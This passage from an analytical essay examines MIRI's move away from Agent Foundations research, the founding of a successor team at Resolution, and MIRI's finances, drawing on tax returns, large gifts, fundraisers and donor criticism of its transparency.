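Bensinger replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and expected to support more kinds of it in future. Its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations "in particular" to keep funding it, although Bensinger thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI remained open to promising alignment projects, including ones that would be valuable only if a pause happened.

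This answers the charge that MIRI had given up on alignment altogether, but not the question about sponsorship. MIRI would have needed much less hope to sponsor an independent group with other people's money than to pay for the team itself. Sponsorship would still have taken some of MIRI's attention, which may have been the reason against it, but Bensinger did not say so.

Another footnote to the January 2024 strategy update gives Soares and Yudkowsky's more radical answer. They believed that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. Humanity should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave the problem to the smarter people this produces. On this view, a pause is most useful for producing better researchers, and work by today's researchers matters less. The reader had anticipated this too, and pointed out that the smarter people would still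 benefit from inheriting as much earlier work as possible. That seems right, unless today's theories are so mistaken that they would only mislead future researchers.

### Agent Foundations at Resolution

In 2026, Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would continue work at Resolution "in the spirit of" MIRI's former team. Gillen had been one of the researchers Soares mentored, and Eisenstat was still on MIRI's research staff that spring. The new team's first projects concern how minds form concepts, when one intelligent system can trust another, and the foundations of game theory. It plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior staff later.

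Resolution is a large nonprofit started by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the alignment research group Timaeus. It wants strong reasons to believe that a superintelligent system will be safe before anyone trains one. It hopes to find them by combining theory with experiment and using AI to automate much of the research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows that it has the money to try.

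Gillen had worried that automating alignment research might also help make AI more capable, and he wrote that joining Resolution did not mean endorsing everything else it did. He also did not think MIRI had its priorities wrong. He expected his team's work to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and he thought delaying or stopping the race towards it was generally more important than technical safety research.

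## Reserves, spending and appeals to donors

MIRI paid for its reorganisation out of savings. Donors had given it far more in 2020 and 2021 than it spent in those years, so it could hire communications staff and governance researchers before it knew whether anyone wanted to fund them.

### The gifts of 2020 and 2021

Most of the money came from three gifts. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a record of the grant, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided $6,243,750 of this. A year later, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported $15,592,829 from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4,378,159 from Buterin, a co-founder of the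 cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

These donors were giving to a research institute. In its 2019 appeal, MIRI expected to have 20 researchers by February 2020 and to add about ten more by the end of 2021 (MIRI, 2019). It then cut back its research, and money it had expected to spend on growth became a reserve. Nothing suggests that this broke a promise. Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support, and the only condition MIRI reported on the anonymous gift limited when it could be spent. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. That schedule alone set aside $8.1 million for 2024 and later, about two-fifths of what MIRI had at the end of 2023.

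US charities must file an annual financial return, Form 990, so outsiders can check these amounts. The figures below come from the page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* in the news organisation ProPublica's database of these returns. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5M | $6.1M | $8.6M |
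| 2020 | $7.6M | $7.7M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $25.8M | $6.8M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $1.6M | $5.3M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1.2M | $6.9M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $0.6M | $6.5M | $15.2M |

The returns are consistent with MIRI's announcements. The three gifts total $27.7 million, or 83% of the $33.4 million in contributions that MIRI reported for 2020 and 2021. The two cryptocurrency gifts are $5.8 million less than the 2021 total. If MIRI recorded half of the Open Philanthropy grant that year, other donors gave about $2 million, which is plausible.

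In November 2021 MIRI said it would not run a formal fundraiser that year, and it did not run one until 2025. From 2022 to 2024 it spent $18.7 million and received $3.4 million in contributions. In October 2023, the month it announced its new leadership, it told a monthly donor that it had about $20 million, enough for nearly three years at that year's rate of spending.

MIRI attributes its comfortable position to both the cryptocurrency gifts and its reduced research, but the gifts mattered much more. They were worth $20 million, whereas continuing to spend at the 2020 rate would have cost MIRI about $4.4 million more over the three years from 2022. Without the gifts, MIRI's actual spending would have used up its money around the end of 2023, shortly before it published its new strategy.

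### The fundraiser MIRI did not hold

In April 2024 Stewart wrote in the newsletter that MIRI planned to raise some money that year because its staff was growing again, and that it might hold its first end-of-year fundraiser since 2019. In May, MIRI said in its communications strategy that it would be fundraising later in the year "for the first time in five years".

In December, instead of holding its planned fundraiser, MIRI (2024) published a short post by Vermeer (from here on, the December 2024 funding update) explaining that it did not urgently need more money. MIRI aims to hold at least two years' spending in reserve and had expected to fall below that level by then. But it had spent less than expected, and its investments, mostly in US and foreign shares and bonds, had done well.

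The update put yearly spending from 2019 to 2023 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, which agrees closely with the tax returns. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and finish the year with $16 million. For 2025 it forecast spending of $6.5 million to $7 million, depending mostly on hiring. At that rate, $16 million would last 2.3 to 2.5 years. MIRI estimated "just over two years", presumably because it expected spending to keep rising. This turned out to be about right, as it spent roughly $7.1 million in 2025 and budgeted $8 million for 2026, a total of $15.1 million.

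The estimate for 2024 was less accurate. MIRI's tax return shows spending of $6.5 million, about $0.9 million more than MIRI had projected with only weeks of the year left. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since MIRI's liabilities rose by about $1.1 million during 2024 and the return may include costs incurred but not yet paid. Reserves were close to the forecast either way, at $16.5 million before subtracting liabilities and $15.2 million after.

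MIRI was much less sure about future income. It did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy. It thought the new work might be easier to fund, because the argument for it was simpler and less technical, and because the risk of extinction from AI was getting more attention. If funding proved harder to raise, MIRI would have to "drastically change our plans and scale back our ambitions". It therefore asked for donations, and for potential donors' opinions, as an early sign of how far it could grow.

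Donors seem to have given little in response. MIRI received $595,907 in contributions in 2024, the lowest amount in returns going back to 2010, although it made this request only in the last month of the year. In 2025 it spent $7.1 million and its reserves fell by about $6 million, so its income for the year, including any investment gains, must have been around $1 million. Because MIRI put off the fundraiser, it spent another year's money on the new strategy before properly testing whether donors would support it, though by then it also had a bestselling book to show them.

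### The $6 million target

MIRI's fundraising target for December 2025 was $6 million, the difference between two years of spending at about $8 million a year and the $10 million it expected to have at the start of 2026, though it thought its annual spending could exceed $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had offered to match the first $1.6 million from other donors, so MIRI needed $4.4 million from them to reach the target. It also set a stretch target of $10 million, to hire faster and try more experiments.

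How urgent this was depends on the two-year rule, which was stricter than MIRI's earlier one. In 2019 it had wanted between 1.25 and 1.5 years of reserves and called that "exactly where we want to be". The $10 million it already had would cover 1.25 years at the new budget, so by the old standard it needed at most another $2 million. MIRI wanted two years of reserves so that it could hire people and start long projects with more confidence. That is sensible for an organisation unsure of its donors, but it means that MIRI was raising money to increase its reserves rather than to avoid imminent cuts. It could not count on income from the book, which had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

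MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors gave $1,802,437, which secured the full match and brought the total to $3,402,437, or 57% of the target. More than 70% of the donors' money came on or after 25 December, and nearly a third came on the 31st.

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest. Instead, an anonymous donor got in touch in January and gave $2.9 million to complete the target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. These gifts brought the total raised to $16.3 million. Together with the $10 million MIRI had expected to hold, that would pay for more than three years at the 2026 budget. MIRI said it had "roughly tripled" its reserves, though on these figures they grew to about 2.6 times the expected amount.

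MIRI also called the December campaign its largest fundraiser ever, which is true only if matching funds are included. According to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), 358 donors gave just over $2.5 million in the 2017 campaign. About 350 donors gave $0.7 million less in 2025. MIRI pointed out that cryptocurrency prices had been falling in late 2025 and that it had often raised a lot from cryptocurrency donors in boom years.

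### Whether the donors of 2019 came back

Of the donors in December 2025, 155 had given to MIRI before and 195 had not. The returning donors gave about $1.1 million (62% of the total) and the new donors about $0.7 million (38%). The returning donors alone gave nearly twice the $601,120 that 259 donors gave in the 2019 campaign, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020).

So many past supporters were willing to fund the new work. But MIRI did not report how many of them had given in 2019. Even if all 155 had, about 100 of that year's 259 donors did not give again in 2025. These counts are rough because MIRI treats all anonymous donors as one. Donors' reasons for not giving again also can't be determined from these figures. Some may have disliked the new strategy, while others may have lost interest or had less to give.

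The 2019 campaign is a poor baseline because MIRI was already losing some support before it changed direction. MIRI had hoped to raise $1 million that year, after raising $947,000 the year before. Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with its policy of keeping research private or had too little published work to judge it by. Others were waiting for cryptocurrency prices to recover. MIRI's governance papers and public campaign may suit the donors who had wanted to see results.

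Campaign donors had never been MIRI's main source of money. The $601,120 was about 13% of its contributions for 2019. In February of that year, Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, according to the funder's grant record, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists Open Philanthropy's total giving as $15.9 million, the most of any named donor. MIRI's plans depended far more on funders of this size than on the 155 people who gave again in December.

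Moskovitz's gift is the best evidence about those funders. His foundation supplied most of the 2020 grant, when MIRI was doing research, and he has now given more than that whole grant, even though MIRI's main work is now communications and policy. The $2.9 million donor may be an old supporter or a new one. The new strategy has found funding, but these two people gave 79% of the $16.3 million. Without their gifts, MIRI would have had about $13.4 million, or 1.7 years' spending, and would have had to keep asking for donations.

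### What MIRI tells its donors

After MIRI posted its December 2024 funding update on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader found it unusual that an end-of-year review contained "barely any details" of the year's work, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups working on AI risk. A member of the communications team, replying for MIRI (2024), agreed that the post was light on details. The staff member said that much of the year had gone into hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing projects that MIRI would announce later, and thought it reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper request for funds the following year.

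That was a fair answer for a post that was hardly asking for money. It made the 2025 appeal the place to give a fuller account, and the appeal did describe the book, the draft treaty and the governance team's work at some length. In a footnote, it also divided the 2026 budget into three parts:

| Area | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach, including communications | $2.0M | $1.2M | $3.2M |
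| Operations | $1.3M | $1.2M | $2.6M |
| Research, including most governance work | $2.1M | $0.2M | $2.3M |

MIRI rounded the figures, so the parts do not always add up exactly. Staff account for about two-thirds of the total, including $0.6 million to $1 million for new positions. Outreach gets the most, in line with MIRI's new priorities. But MIRI combined its remaining alignment research with most of its governance work, so donors cannot tell how much either receives. It warned that the summary was oversimplified.

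A forum reader wanted a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the last several years. The reader assumed that MIRI was withholding details for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, and suggested that it could at least describe the type of each secret project and the hours it took. The reader thought that keeping quiet might work with a few large private donors but was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public.

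A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the reason. MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one exhaustively. So it was asking for support from donors who would back a series of experiments. The employee said people who wanted to buy "a specific known product" should give MIRI less.

The reader objected that plenty of charities change their projects often and still have to tell funders which ones worked, which failed and how they know. The employee then gave a personal opinion, calling both the Agent Foundations team and the book a "slam dunk" and saying that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI mostly set budgets by asking whether something was worth doing and then looking for the money. The employee could not offer a comparison that would help an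 outsider judge future projects, because MIRI meant to try things it had never done before.

The reply is candid, but donors still have to rely on MIRI's own judgement of its work. The reader had asked how MIRI knew that a project had succeeded, and the employee gave verdicts with little evidence that an outsider could check. MIRI could publish its past spending by project and still be free to choose the next one.

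Another commenter argued that MIRI should expect close scrutiny because it was asking for money that could otherwise go to the world's poorest people, to farm animals or to other AI safety groups. The commenter also mentioned that MIRI paid Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year. According to its tax returns, MIRI paid him $599,970 in 2024, about 9% of its spending, up from $188,233 in 2022.
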